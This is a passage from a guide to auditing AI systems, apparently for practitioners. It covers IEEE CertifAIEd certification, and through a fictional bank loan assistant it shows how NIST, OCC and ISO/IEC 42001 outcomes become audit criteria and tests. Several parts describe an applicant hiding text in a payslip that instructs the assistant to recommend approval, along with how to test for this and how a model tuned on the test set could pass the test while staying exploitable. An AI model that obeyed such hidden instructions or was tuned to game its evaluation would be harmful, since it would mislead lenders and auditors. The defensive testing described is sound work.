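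An auditor applying NIST's MEASURE 2.11 should find many of the choices that NIST leaves open, such as the groups, the data and the metric, recorded in the bias profile, though a documented choice can still be a bad one. The 2022 draft told organisations to define and justify their bias metrics, but Soler Garrido and colleagues wanted more guidance on selecting metrics and thresholds, and thought assessors might need more objective criteria for judging the selection. That draft was incomplete, and IEEE worked on it for almost three more years before approving the standard. But like the AI RMF, the standard is meant for all sectors, which makes it hard to set a single threshold.

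### How much the standards cover

Some other IEEE documents matter to auditors:

- *Privacy.* IEEE 7002-2022 covers an engineering process for products that use the personal data of employees, customers or other people.
- *Fail-safe design.* IEEE 7009 concerns mechanisms that let an autonomous system fail safely. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes its aim as a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing and using them.
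- *Procurement.* IEEE 3119-2025 sets out a process for buying AI, chiefly for public bodies.
- *Overall trustworthiness.* In 2024 IEEE issued a Joint Specification for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, together with the German association VDE and two French organisations, Positive AI and IRT SystemX.

Soler Garrido and colleagues scored how well each document they reviewed covered the proposed AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The scores combine breadth and depth, and a score of 1 means full coverage in the right amount of detail. The reviewers intended the scores only as a rough indication. A dash means they gave no score.

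| Requirement in the proposed AI Act | IEEE 7000 | IEEE 7001 (draft) | IEEE 7003 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Record keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

The transparency standard, IEEE 7001, scores lowest of the three on transparency for users, because the proposed Act specified what a product's instructions for use must contain and IEEE 7001 is mostly about explaining how a system behaves. Its strength is record keeping, because investigators need good logs. The three documents offer very little on accuracy and robustness, so an auditor who wants to know how often the ranking tool is wrong will need a test method from elsewhere.

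### How CertifAIEd's criteria work

Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a CertifAIEd certificate applies to a product, service or system. IEEE offers criteria in four areas:

- *Transparency*: the values built into a design, and openness about the choices behind it
- *Accountability*: the continuing responsibility of people and organisations for what their systems do
- *Algorithmic bias*: the prevention of systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes
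- *Privacy*: respect for the private life and public identity of individuals and groups

These criteria are separate from the standards. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, which contains the public part of the transparency criteria, carries a notice that it is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". A buyer therefore can't tell from a CertifAIEd mark for transparency which levels of IEEE 7001 the product reaches.

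Groups of volunteer experts wrote the criteria by looking for factors that promote a quality such as transparency, which IEEE calls *drivers*, and factors that undermine it, called *inhibitors*. For transparency, they chose six drivers, including clear and consistent operation and users' awareness that they are dealing with an AI system. The three inhibitors are obscuring what the system does, worrying about liability, and protecting trade secrets.

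IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* lists five drivers, including human oversight. The inhibitors are errors, inadequate records and "rubber stamping", which means doing the minimum to comply or to look compliant. According to Soler Garrido and colleagues, the drivers for algorithmic bias include justified protected characteristics and monitoring the system's behaviour.

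Each driver leads to one or more requirements for the organisation. An inhibitor leads to a requirement to counteract it, so the organisation has to show, for example, that it has a process for managing errors. For each requirement, IEEE states whether it is mandatory or recommended, who has to meet it, what evidence they should supply and how to score that evidence.

For human oversight, the organisation must "demonstrate human oversight capability throughout the product, service, or system life cycle". This includes a way for people to intervene and measures to limit any harm that their intervention might cause. For the ranking tool, the evidence would be:

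- explanation tools, in place from the design phase, that help people understand and review the system
- human review in proportion to the system, which for hiring decisions means review throughout its life
- a protocol for human intervention
- a protocol for "black box" situations
- management's signed approval of the intended use and its risks
- a chart showing who is responsible at each stage

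Much of this is paperwork. An employer could supply all of it while its recruiters accepted the tool's list every week without reading any CVs. IEEE calls this kind of compliance rubber stamping. To detect it, an assessor would have to look at what the recruiters do, for instance by counting how often they depart from the ranking.

The evidence receives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 3 is usually a pass, though IEEE allows a higher pass mark where the risk is greater. A separate top-level finding records whether there are critical problems with the mandatory requirements.

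Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed the 2019 versions of the criteria and found that scores could depend heavily on the individual assessor. The transparency criteria, for example, relied on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". They thought about half of the accountability criteria were repetitive, abstract, unspecific or not directly applicable to the AI Act, but that IEEE's later guidance on applying the criteria might solve some of these problems. The public accountability specification still calls for "reasonable and proportionate" information for users, and two assessors could easily disagree about what that means.

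Other requirements are much easier to check. One transparency requirement is to log the system's behaviour or outcome for every input and send the logs regularly to a central server for audit. An assessor can compare the number of log entries with the number of applications. A complete log would also let the assessor calculate how often the tool recommends men and women.

IEEE assigns the requirements to five roles: developer, integrator, operator, maintainer and regulator. In the hiring example, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the operator. But most of the public requirements apply to all five roles, so they do not specify whether the vendor or the employer should organise human review. Soler Garrido and colleagues also found the reasons for these assignments unclear.

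It is also unclear whether applicants count as users. Several requirements protect "the user", who should be able to opt out of using the system and challenge its decisions. Recruiters use the ranking tool, but the rankings affect applicants. If an assessor counts only recruiters as users, the employer could meet these requirements without giving applicants any way to object.

The public specifications contain only the first, most general level of criteria. The accountability criteria also have a second level, and the transparency criteria have a second and a third. IEEE licenses its assessment criteria to partner organisations, and trainee assessors must accept confidentiality terms. An outsider can read the general requirement for human oversight but may not be able to see the more detailed checks an assessor applied.

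### The four phases of certification

IEEE divides the process into four phases.

In the enquiry stage, the organisation that wants a certificate meets an IEEE Authorized Assessor. They identify the product, describe how it operates, and agree on the scope, budget and timetable. For the ranking tool, they would have to decide whether to assess only the vendor's software or also how recruiters use it.

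*Ethics profiling.* The organisation and the assessor then agree on which values the product affects and how strongly. The resulting Ethical Risk and Reward Profile determines which of the four areas apply. The ranking tool would probably need the criteria for bias, accountability and privacy, and arguably for transparency.

Profiling also sets the product's impact level. A low-impact product must meet the smallest set of requirements and a medium-impact product a larger one. A high-impact product, which is one likely to harm people's health, safety or welfare, must meet them all. In the accountability specification, the human oversight requirement is marked "high impact", which seems to mean that a medium-impact product could skip it. Since an unfair rejection can keep someone from getting a job, there is a strong argument for treating the ranking tool as high-impact. But the vendor takes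 part in the profiling and would have less work to do at a lower level.

During the assessment, the assessor selects the criteria that fit the profile and gives them to the organisation, which collects the evidence. The assessor explains what each requirement means and comments on the evidence. The organisation then writes a *Case for Ethics*, which explains in detail how the product meets each applicable criterion. On human oversight, the vendor's Case for Ethics might describe how a recruiter can override a ranking, citing the intervention protocol, the signed approval and the chart of responsibilities.

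*Certification.* An IEEE Authorized Certifier independently reviews the Case for Ethics and related material and writes an assessment report that may suggest improvements. If the product meets the criteria, the certifier issues the certificate, lets the organisation use the CertifAIEd mark and adds the product to a registry.

The assessor helps the organisation prepare, much as a consultant would, while the certifier decides whether the product passes. An assessor who works under the vendor's control is a first party, even if they come from another company. IEEE suggests that organisations may want Authorized Assessors on their own staff. The independence of a CertifAIEd certificate therefore depends mainly on the certifier.

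The certifier relies heavily on the organisation's own documents. A careful certifier may spot a weak argument but could easily miss a fact the organisation left out. The vendor of the ranking tool could truthfully report that version 4 passed a bias test on the vendor's own CVs. The certifier would learn about the ratio of 0.70 only by asking for logs from an employer.

To become an assessor, a person typically takes a four- or five-day course, passes an exam and submits a "Case for Competence", which IEEE evaluates before authorising them. Consultancies and test laboratories can also become partners and offer assessment, certification or both. A buyer should ask whether the same firm advised the vendor and issued the certificate.

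### What the public can learn from a certificate

IEEE's best-known example is the City of Vienna. On its programme page, IEEE quotes Peter Weinelt, whom it identifies as the city's deputy director general. He emphasises data security and data protection, and says the city relied on IEEE's international expertise while developing the software and "had our program ethically certified". IEEE has also published a blog post on how it applied the CertifAIEd framework to Vienna.

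The quotation is a testimonial from a satisfied customer and does not identify the software, the criteria or the scores. It is evidence that the city obtained a certificate, but not that the software treats people well. It also raises a question about independence, because IEEE experts apparently advised on the software before IEEE's own programme certified it.

None of the four phases, as IEEE describes them, requires an organisation to publish its Case for Ethics or the certifier's report. IEEE's certification page links to its registry of certified products, where a buyer can check whether a mark is genuine and look for recent certificates. However, a buyer can't tell from the mark alone how narrowly the organisation and the assessor drew the scope or which impact level they chose.

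According to IEEE's accountability specification, certification becomes less effective during its period of validity unless someone updates it to match changes in technology, law and public expectations. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the Case for Ethics and the assessment report, and check that both describe the version now on sale.

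## Fitting the audit criteria to one system

An auditor who goes through the AI RMF's 72 subcategories one by one will spend a lot of time on some that hardly matter for the product in question. It works better to start from the system and the harm it could do:

1. Draw the boundary of the system.
2. Describe how people use it and whom it affects.
3. List the ways it could cause harm.
4. Assign it a risk tier, which determines how strict the audit will be.
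5. Select the outcomes that address those harms, from the AI RMF, a standard or a law.
6. Write each outcome as an audit criterion, with a metric, a threshold and acceptable evidence.
7. Name the person who has to act if the system fails the criterion.
8. Record what the audit leaves out, and why.

The order matters. An organisation that selects outcomes before it has listed the harms can easily end up selecting whatever it already measures.

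### A loan assistant and the harm it could do

Suppose a US bank gives its loan officers an assistant built on a vendor's language model. (The bank and its figures are invented.) For each personal loan application, the assistant reads the form, payslips and bank statements, and writes a one-page summary. It compares the application with the bank's lending policy and suggests that the officer approve it, decline it or ask for more information. The officer decides, and the assistant drafts the letter to the applicant.

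*Boundary.* The audit should cover the system-in-use, meaning the model together with the workflow, people, tools and authority around it. Here that includes the software that reads scanned payslips, the copy of the lending policy that the assistant consults, and the officers' decisions. If the scanning software misreads an income of $4,100 as $1,400, the error can harm the applicant even if the language model works perfectly.

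The assistant also receives a credit score from a conventional statistical model, which the bank audits separately. That model is outside this audit's boundary, but the auditor should document the connection between the two systems. Otherwise both audits could miss a case where the assistant receives the wrong applicant's score. The auditor also records the configuration, the exact combination of model version, prompt, data, tools and settings that the test results apply to.

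Loan officers use the assistant, and its output affects applicants and co-signers. Some applicants need separate attention, such as self-employed people whose monthly income varies. The system description should also cover how staff actually work. An officer who handles 40 applications in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, so some officers will probably read only the summary.

*Harms.* The bank's list might begin with these:

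- A summary contains a wrong or invented figure, and the officer refuses a sound application or approves a loan that the applicant can't repay.
- The assistant treats applicants differently because of their names, or because of something else that goes with sex or ethnicity.
- Officers accept its suggestions without checking them.
- A refusal letter gives a plausible reason that was not the real one. US lenders have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, or tell them that they can ask for them.
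- An applicant uploads a payslip with hidden text that instructs the assistant to recommend approval.
- An applicant complains, and nobody can reconstruct what happened.

The bank should ask its complaints staff to add to the list, because they hear about failures that the developers would not think of.

### How the bank regulator's framework sorts uses by risk

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners review how banks use AI, including for credit decisions. The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

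The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the AI, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may call for tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation.

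Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors a bank could consider before deployment and after a material change. These include whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, how well anyone can explain the output, and what the system has permission to do.

For the loan assistant, these factors conflict. A wrong refusal can push someone towards a much more expensive lender, and bank statements are sensitive data. But the assistant has little autonomy on paper, because an officer approves every decision before it takes effect. The OCC's framework calls this "human-in-the-loop", as opposed to "human-on-the-loop", in which a person monitors the system and can step in.

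The auditor should check whether the officers use their own judgment when they approve the system's suggestions. Suppose the logs show that officers follow 98% of the suggestions and spend a median of two minutes on each application. The suggestions may be very good, or the bank may have handed over more of the decision to the system than its procedures state. Until a test shows which, the cautious choice is to place the system in the highest of the bank's three tiers, which requires larger samples and an assessor from outside the lending department.

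The bank does not have to use the OCC's framework. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. But Morrison Foerster notes that it gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider.

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An invented income figure is a credit risk and a misleading refusal letter is a compliance risk, so the bank can make its existing heads of credit and compliance responsible for them.

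About 79% of US banks answer to state agencies instead, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### From outcomes to criteria

For the loan assistant, MEASURE 2.5 (validity and reliability) has to cover the accuracy of the summaries. The bank has to define an error and decide what to count before "the summaries are accurate" can serve as a criterion.

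Suppose an auditor compares 600 summaries with the original documents. Each summary contains about 20 statements, and 18 of the summaries contain one wrong statement each. The error rate is 3% per summary (18 in 600) but 0.15% per statement (18 in about 12,000). If the bank's limit is 1%, the assistant fails on the per-summary rate and easily passes on the per-statement rate. The per-summary rate is the better choice here, because an officer makes one decision per summary and a single wrong income figure can change that decision.

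The bank also needs a reason for the limit. It could look at summaries that officers wrote by hand the year before. If 2% of those contained a material error, a limit of 1% would require the assistant to do clearly better than the staff it helps.

Here are six criteria that the bank might adopt:

| Criterion | Evidence | Owner | AI RMF | IEEE | For a credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
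| 1. No more than 6 of 600 summaries contain a material error | Random sample from the last quarter, compared with the original documents | Head of consumer lending | MEASURE 2.5 | None | Different |
| 2. Changing the applicant's name alters the suggestion at most 1 percentage point more often than rerunning the same application | 1,000 past applications, each run twice unchanged and once with a new name | Fair-lending officer | MEASURE 2.11 | IEEE 7003, evaluation of bias | Different |
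| 3. Officers catch at least 90% of errors planted in summaries | 200 training cases, worked at normal speed | Branch operations manager | MAP 3.5 | CertifAIEd accountability criteria, human oversight | Different |
| 4. Every reason in a refusal letter matches the file and the reason the officer recorded before seeing the draft | 200 refusals | Head of compliance | MEASURE 2.9 | IEEE 7001, explanations for users | Different |
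| 5. No hidden instruction changes a suggestion | 300 test documents | Head of information security | MEASURE 2.7 | None | Not needed |
| 6. The log holds the documents, configuration, suggestion and decision for every application | Whole log, compared with the register of applications | Head of IT operations | MEASURE 2.8 | IEEE 7001, logs for investigators | Almost the same |

Two criteria have no counterpart in IEEE 7000, 7001 or 7003. Soler Garrido and colleagues likewise found that the drafts they reviewed offered little on accuracy and security.

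In criterion 2, the auditor needs the unchanged reruns because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If 2% of suggestions change on a rerun and 2.6% change with a new name, the name accounts for only about 0.6 percentage points. The auditor should still check which way the suggestions change, since even a small effect matters if it always goes against the same group. The test will not reveal bias that works through postcodes or gaps between jobs, so the bank would need other pairs of applications for those.

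Criterion 3 tests whether the officers who follow 98% of suggestions really agree with them. If they catch nearly all the planted errors, they probably do. If they catch only half, the bank can't rely on them to correct the assistant. The auditor uses training cases because an error planted in a real application could lead the bank to deny someone a loan.

The owner of a criterion needs enough authority to act on a failure. The head of consumer lending can't retrain the vendor's model, but can demand a fix from the vendor or tell branches to stop using the summaries.

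Finally, the bank records which criteria it left out. It might omit environmental impact (MEASURE 2.12) because the assistant handles only a few thousand applications a month. A useful entry gives that reason, the name of the person who approved it and a review date. Some reasons should make an auditor suspicious. For example, the bank might omit MEASURE 3.3, which covers how affected people can report problems and appeal, because "the complaints department handles this". The auditor can then ask how many complaints about the assistant that department has received, and whether applicants know that the bank uses one.

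### What changes for a credit-scoring model

A conventional credit-scoring model works on a fixed set of numbers, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. A common type, logistic regression, calculates the probability p that a borrower will default as follows:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x values describe the applicant, and the b values are weights that the developers estimated from past loans. The same applicant always receives the same score, and an auditor can recalculate it by hand.

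There are no summaries to check, so criterion 1 becomes a comparison of predictions with results. Among borrowers the model gave a 5% chance of default, about 5% should default. This check is also incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

For criterion 2, the auditor would compare approval rates and prediction errors between groups. Changing the name on an application would not be a useful test, because the model does not use names and would pass even if its weight on postcodes disadvantaged an ethnic minority. Comparing groups is hard because US lenders generally may not ask applicants for personal loans about their sex or ethnicity, so auditors often have to estimate these from names and addresses.

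An officer can't find a planted error in a score by rereading a payslip, so criterion 3 would cover how often officers override the score and whether they record good reasons. For criterion 4, the auditor can calculate how much each input lowered the score and check that the letter names the inputs that lowered it most. For the loan assistant, criterion 4 relies on the officer's record instead, because the reasons a language model gives may not be what led to its suggestion. False figures can change the score, but hidden instructions can't, because the score comes from a formula.

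The two systems also come under different OCC guidance. According to the OCC, the principles in its 2026 bulletin on model risk apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, while the November framework is more relevant to generative or agentic models. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that banks should generally validate conventional models before first use, with rigour that matches the models' complexity and importance. The same applies to vendor models, and the bank should document any customisation.

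### Profiles and overlays

NIST distinguishes several kinds of AI RMF profile. A *use-case profile* covers one application, such as hiring or lending. A *cross-sectoral profile* covers a technology or activity that many sectors share, as the Generative AI Profile does. A *current profile* describes how an organisation manages its risks now, and a *target profile* describes what it wants to achieve.

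The bank's six criteria, together with its record of omissions, amount to a target profile for one use case. The audit findings help fill in the current profile. If the target is errors in at most 1% of summaries and the auditor finds 3%, the bank knows it has to reduce the error rate. NIST does not prescribe a template, so another bank's profile for a similar assistant might look quite different.

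A profile can also rank outcomes without dropping any. NIST did this in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. As National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) explains, the draft covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each subcategory in each area. Where AI raises no special issue, NIST states that standard cybersecurity practices apply. An auditor can then tell that NIST considered the subcategory, which would be unclear if the profile left it out.

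An *overlay* is more specific. It adapts an existing catalogue of controls to one type of system by adding some controls, removing others and filling in details. NIST is developing a set called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), based on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. National Law Review describes COSAiS as implementation-level guidance to complement the outcomes in the Cyber AI Profile. NIST's original proposal included a separate overlay for generative AI assistants.

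For the loan assistant, a profile might include the outcome that the bank protects the system from manipulation. An overlay might include a control that lets the assistant's account read application files but not change them. An auditor can check that control in a few minutes by looking at the account's settings. But the overlays concern security, so the bank would still need to find criteria for accuracy and fairness elsewhere.

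### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Statement of Applicability

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to justify its selection in writing. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. The standard's requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, follow the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality, so a company already certified to either can extend its existing system.

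The clauses follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting:

- *Plan.* The organisation defines the scope of its management system, sets a policy, assigns roles and assesses its risks. It also assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.
- *Do.* It provides staff and resources, and puts its plans into operation.
- *Check.* It monitors the results, carries out internal audits and has senior managers review the system.
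- *Act.* It corrects what went wrong and looks for improvements.

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation decides which controls it needs for the risks it has found, then compares its choice with the annex to check for omissions. It can also add controls of its own. It then writes a *Statement of Applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies the inclusions and exclusions.

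The bank might exclude a control on how an organisation acquires data for developing AI, on the grounds that the vendor trained the model. The certifier's auditor could then ask whether anyone has since adjusted the assistant using the bank's past loan decisions. If so, the exclusion is not justified, and the adjustment may have introduced biases from those decisions into the assistant.

Certification starts with a two-stage audit. The auditors first review documents and check that the organisation is ready, then check whether it does what the documents describe. Dhiman writes that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

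ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars the certifier from consulting on the management systems it certifies, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers what the audit team has to know about AI and how long an audit should take. Without such rules, a certifier could send someone who knows quality management well but can't judge whether the bank's test cases resemble its applicants, or could allow too little time to check.

| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
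|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with requirements |
| Main subject | How an organisation manages AI risk over a system's life | The organisation's management system |
| Contents | 72 outcomes | Clauses 4 to 10, and 38 controls in Annex A |
| What an organisation may leave out | Any outcome | Annex A controls, with a written justification, but none of clauses 4 to 10 |
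| Outside check | None built in | Certification, by a body that should follow ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Pass mark for a system's behaviour | None | None |

The bank could use ISO/IEC 42001 to run its AI management and the AI RMF to decide what to measure in each system, but neither would set the 1% limit on errors.

### Crosswalks between frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework with those of another. Saxton's comparison of privately written controls with the AI RMF is one example, and NIST has published several. With a crosswalk, the bank can use the same test of its summaries as evidence under more than one framework.

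Dhiman argues that crosswalks between the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF often hide three differences that no table can remove. First, only the Act is binding. Second, they govern different things. The Act covers AI systems and the companies that supply and use them, ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, and the AI RMF covers the work of managing risk. Third, they treat risk differently. Under the Act, a system's risk tier depends mainly on whether its purpose appears on a list, whereas NIST has organisations assess risk in context.

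The loan assistant shows why the third difference matters. The Act's list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the assistant would probably be high-risk if the bank used it in the EU, however well officers checked its work, while the OCC's method allows a lower tier if oversight is strong. A crosswalk could correctly match "risk classification" in the two documents by topic, but the bank could not reuse its answer from one for the other.

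Dhiman proposes keeping one library of controls and evidence but recording the result of each framework's risk assessment separately. This seems sensible, though Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the model in long-term field studies.

Deadlines also change, so a crosswalk needs a date on it. In May 2026, for example, EU legislators agreed to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as credit assessment until 2 December 2027.

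### Adaptations to a sector, a country or a technology

*Finance.* The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, released a version of the AI RMF for financial services in February 2026. According to the newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup*, it has 230 control objectives, more than three times the number of NIST's subcategories. The bank in the example could start from these objectives, though it would still have to set most of its own limits.

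*Critical infrastructure.* *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a NIST profile for AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors the profile will cover, and invites people who work in those sectors to join a group helping to shape it. The April concept note announces the profile but does not supply criteria.

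Such a profile could change what even basic outcomes require, such as MANAGE 2.4, the subcategory on switching a system off. If the loan assistant misbehaves, the bank can switch it off and officers can read the payslips themselves, so the bank might need only a written procedure. A water company that switches off the AI controlling its pumps needs something else to control them within seconds, so it would need a tested backup.

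Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, adapts the AI RMF to Canadian law. Canada has no general AI statute, and an organisation that operates nationally may face federal rules and different rules in several provinces. Etemad's method is to extract the requirements from each law, check them for overlaps and conflicts, and assign them to a single set of controls, so that one assessment can serve several regulators.

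SCITUS takes its risk tiers from the four impact levels that the Canadian government uses for its own automated decisions. At level III, which means high impact, the controls include peer review for federal bodies, an accountability framework in Ontario and a more thorough privacy assessment in Quebec. Etemad applies the framework to three cases:

- a federal system that sorts visa applications, at level III
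- an AI tool that screens X-rays and other scans in an Ontario hospital
- a private company's hiring tool in Quebec, where a privacy law covers automated decisions

Etemad explains that a diagnostic tool in an Ontario hospital may have to satisfy medical device regulations, the province's law on public-sector AI, federal privacy law and professional medical standards, each with its own assessment.

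These cases are weak evidence that SCITUS works. Etemad promises "three case studies with quantitative metrics and expert validation" in the introduction, but labels all three "illustrative scenarios" in the headings, and is affiliated with a company called Scitus Solutions. The cases show how someone could apply the framework, but not that a real hospital did so and saved time or found more faults. An adaptation can also become outdated quickly. SCITUS grew from 31 controls in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026, partly because of new threats involving AI agents and the companies that supply AI components.

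*AI agents.* An agent carries out tasks with software tools instead of only producing text. Dhiman reports that community groups have proposed an AI RMF profile for agents, and sees a widening gap between agents and all three frameworks in the comparison. The loan assistant would become an agent if the bank let it request missing documents from applicants or pay out small loans by itself. Most of the six criteria would still apply, but they concern what the assistant writes, so the bank would need new ones for its actions, such as a maximum payment and a list of accounts it can't access. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework adds that a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit.

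### Whether tailoring makes an audit too easy

The bank can make its own audit easier at every step of this procedure. It could draw the boundary around the model and leave out the officers, or describe the assistant as a drafting aid and put it in a low tier. CertifAIEd has the same weakness, because the organisation takes part in setting its product's impact level.

Tailoring also makes audit results hard to compare. Suppose one bank allows errors in 1% of summaries and another allows errors in 1% of statements. If each summary contains 20 statements, the second bank allows an average of one error in every five summaries. That is 20 times as many errors as the first bank allows, assuming each faulty summary contains only one. Both banks could truthfully say that their assistants had passed an audit based on the AI RMF with a 1% limit.

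A single checklist for every system would not solve this. If regulators made everyone run the test with changed names, every scoring model that ignores names would get a perfect result. A reader might then conclude that scoring models are fairer than language models, even though the results don't mean the same thing for both.

A more promising answer is to fix a core set of criteria for each type of use and have the auditor add others. Bank supervisors worked this way long before they dealt with AI. *Community Bank Supervision*, an older OCC handbook, includes a core assessment and expanded procedures. For loan assistants, the core might be the error rate per summary, the effect of changing names and the share of planted errors that officers catch. Every bank would calculate these figures in the same way and publish them, even if each set its own limits. Readers could then compare 0.8% with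 3% instead of relying on the word "passed". However, banks may put their effort into the published figures and neglect everything else.

Writing down reasons for omissions makes the bank consider each outcome and gives an auditor something to challenge. But it helps less than it seems to, because the bank can write "not applicable" 30 times, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it to publish its Statement of Applicability. The reasons also cover only outcomes that the bank knows it left out, so if nobody thought of hidden instructions in payslips, the bank will not have recorded why the audit did not test for them.

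Independent review can deal with that problem if the reviewer has some say over the criteria. Bank examiners have this say because they, rather than the bank, tailor the examination. Under the OCC's *Supplemental Examination Procedures for Risk Management of Third-Party Relationships*, they perform only the steps relevant to the examination's scope, and the OCC notes that they will seldom need every step. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has less freedom because, although it can reject a poor justification, it judges the bank's controls largely against risks that the bank assessed using its own risk criteria.

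The bank knows its assistant better than any outsider, so it makes sense for the bank to propose the criteria. An independent reviewer should then be able to add criteria and tighten limits, and both sides should agree on the final list before anyone runs a test. Otherwise, the bank could see that 3% of summaries contain errors but only 0.15% of statements do, and choose the measure with the lower error rate.

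## Designing the tests and combining their results

The bank's first criterion for its loan assistant allows a material error in at most 6 of 600 summaries. Before an auditor can check this, someone has to decide which errors are material, who compares the summaries with the payslips, and what to do when two checkers disagree. If several tests address the same risk, someone also has to decide how to combine their results. A poor choice here can reverse a finding even when the criterion is sound.

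### Planning the tests

In August 2026 NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), a draft method for designing such tests. The assessment puts a system through a set of *Events* and *Tools*. These produce data on *Blocks*, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists by name. For the loan assistant, they might go like this:

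1. *Articulate and organise.* The bank states what it wants to learn, for example how often a wrong figure in a summary reaches a lending decision.
2. *Define and construct.* It splits the question into two Blocks, the accuracy of the summaries and the officers' ability to catch errors. The Events are a comparison of 600 summaries with the original documents and a session in which officers work through 200 training cases. The Tools include the checkers' instructions and the software that records what officers do.
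3. *Apply and measure.* The auditor runs both Events and records the results.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate.* The auditor works out what the results mean together. If 3% of summaries contain a material error and officers miss half of them, about 1.5% of applications reach a decision with a wrong figure. At 4,000 applications a month, that is 60 people. If officers caught 90% of errors, it would be 12.

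The auditor multiplies the two results, 3% and 50%, rather than averaging them, because the tests cover successive steps and an error does harm only if it gets into a summary and the officer then misses it. Multiplying assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, so the auditor should compare real and planted errors before relying on the combined figure.

NIST does not supply a standard list of tests. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, approves of this but expects pressure to turn the method into a checklist. Marks also reports that NIST warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the vendor tuned the assistant on the bank's 300 test documents containing hidden instructions, the assistant would pass the bank's test but might still obey an applicant's hidden instructions if they were worded differently. To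 address this problem, NIST recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions. The bank could also withhold its test documents from the vendor and replace them regularly.

Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, so the details may change. NIST is also preparing a "zero draft" on TEVV, an early text that it writes with public input and then submits to the usual standards process. According to NIST slides, this work is under way on two topics, TEVV and the documentation of datasets and models. NIST's *Outline* for the TEVV text covers specific test methods only in an appendix, because they are so varied and some are immature. Auditors will probably have to keep choosing methods case by case for some time.

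### Running a benchmark and reporting its uncertainty

NIST gives more specific advice on benchmarks in AI 800-2, a draft that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released on 30 January 2026 for the technical staff of developers, deployers and outside evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices in the draft: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

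The bank's test with hidden instructions is a small benchmark, and all three groups of practices matter for it.

*Objective.* The bank wants to know whether an applicant can get the assistant to recommend approval. A public benchmark of attacks hidden in emails would be cheaper, but a good score on it would be weak evidence that the assistant resists attacks hidden in scanned payslips.

The auditor has to test the configuration that officers use, including the payslip scanner, because the scanner may remove some hidden text or make it visible to the model. The auditor also needs to run each document more than once. If an instruction works one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, while 20 runs have an 88% chance of catching it at least once.

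*Reporting.* An audit report should state the uncertainty of each result. Suppose the auditor finds 6 errors in 600 summaries. The assistant just meets the first criterion as worded, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates that would fit this sample, runs from 0.5% to 2.2%. The auditor therefore can't conclude that at most 1% of all the assistant's summaries contain errors. To show that with 95% confidence from a sample of 600, the auditor would have to find no more than one error.

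Questions on a benchmark also differ in difficulty, which a simple average ignores. In a further report, AI 800-3, NIST tries out generalised linear mixed models on results from 22 leading language models and three well-known benchmarks. In a basic version of such a model, the probability p that a language model answers a question correctly depends on two things:

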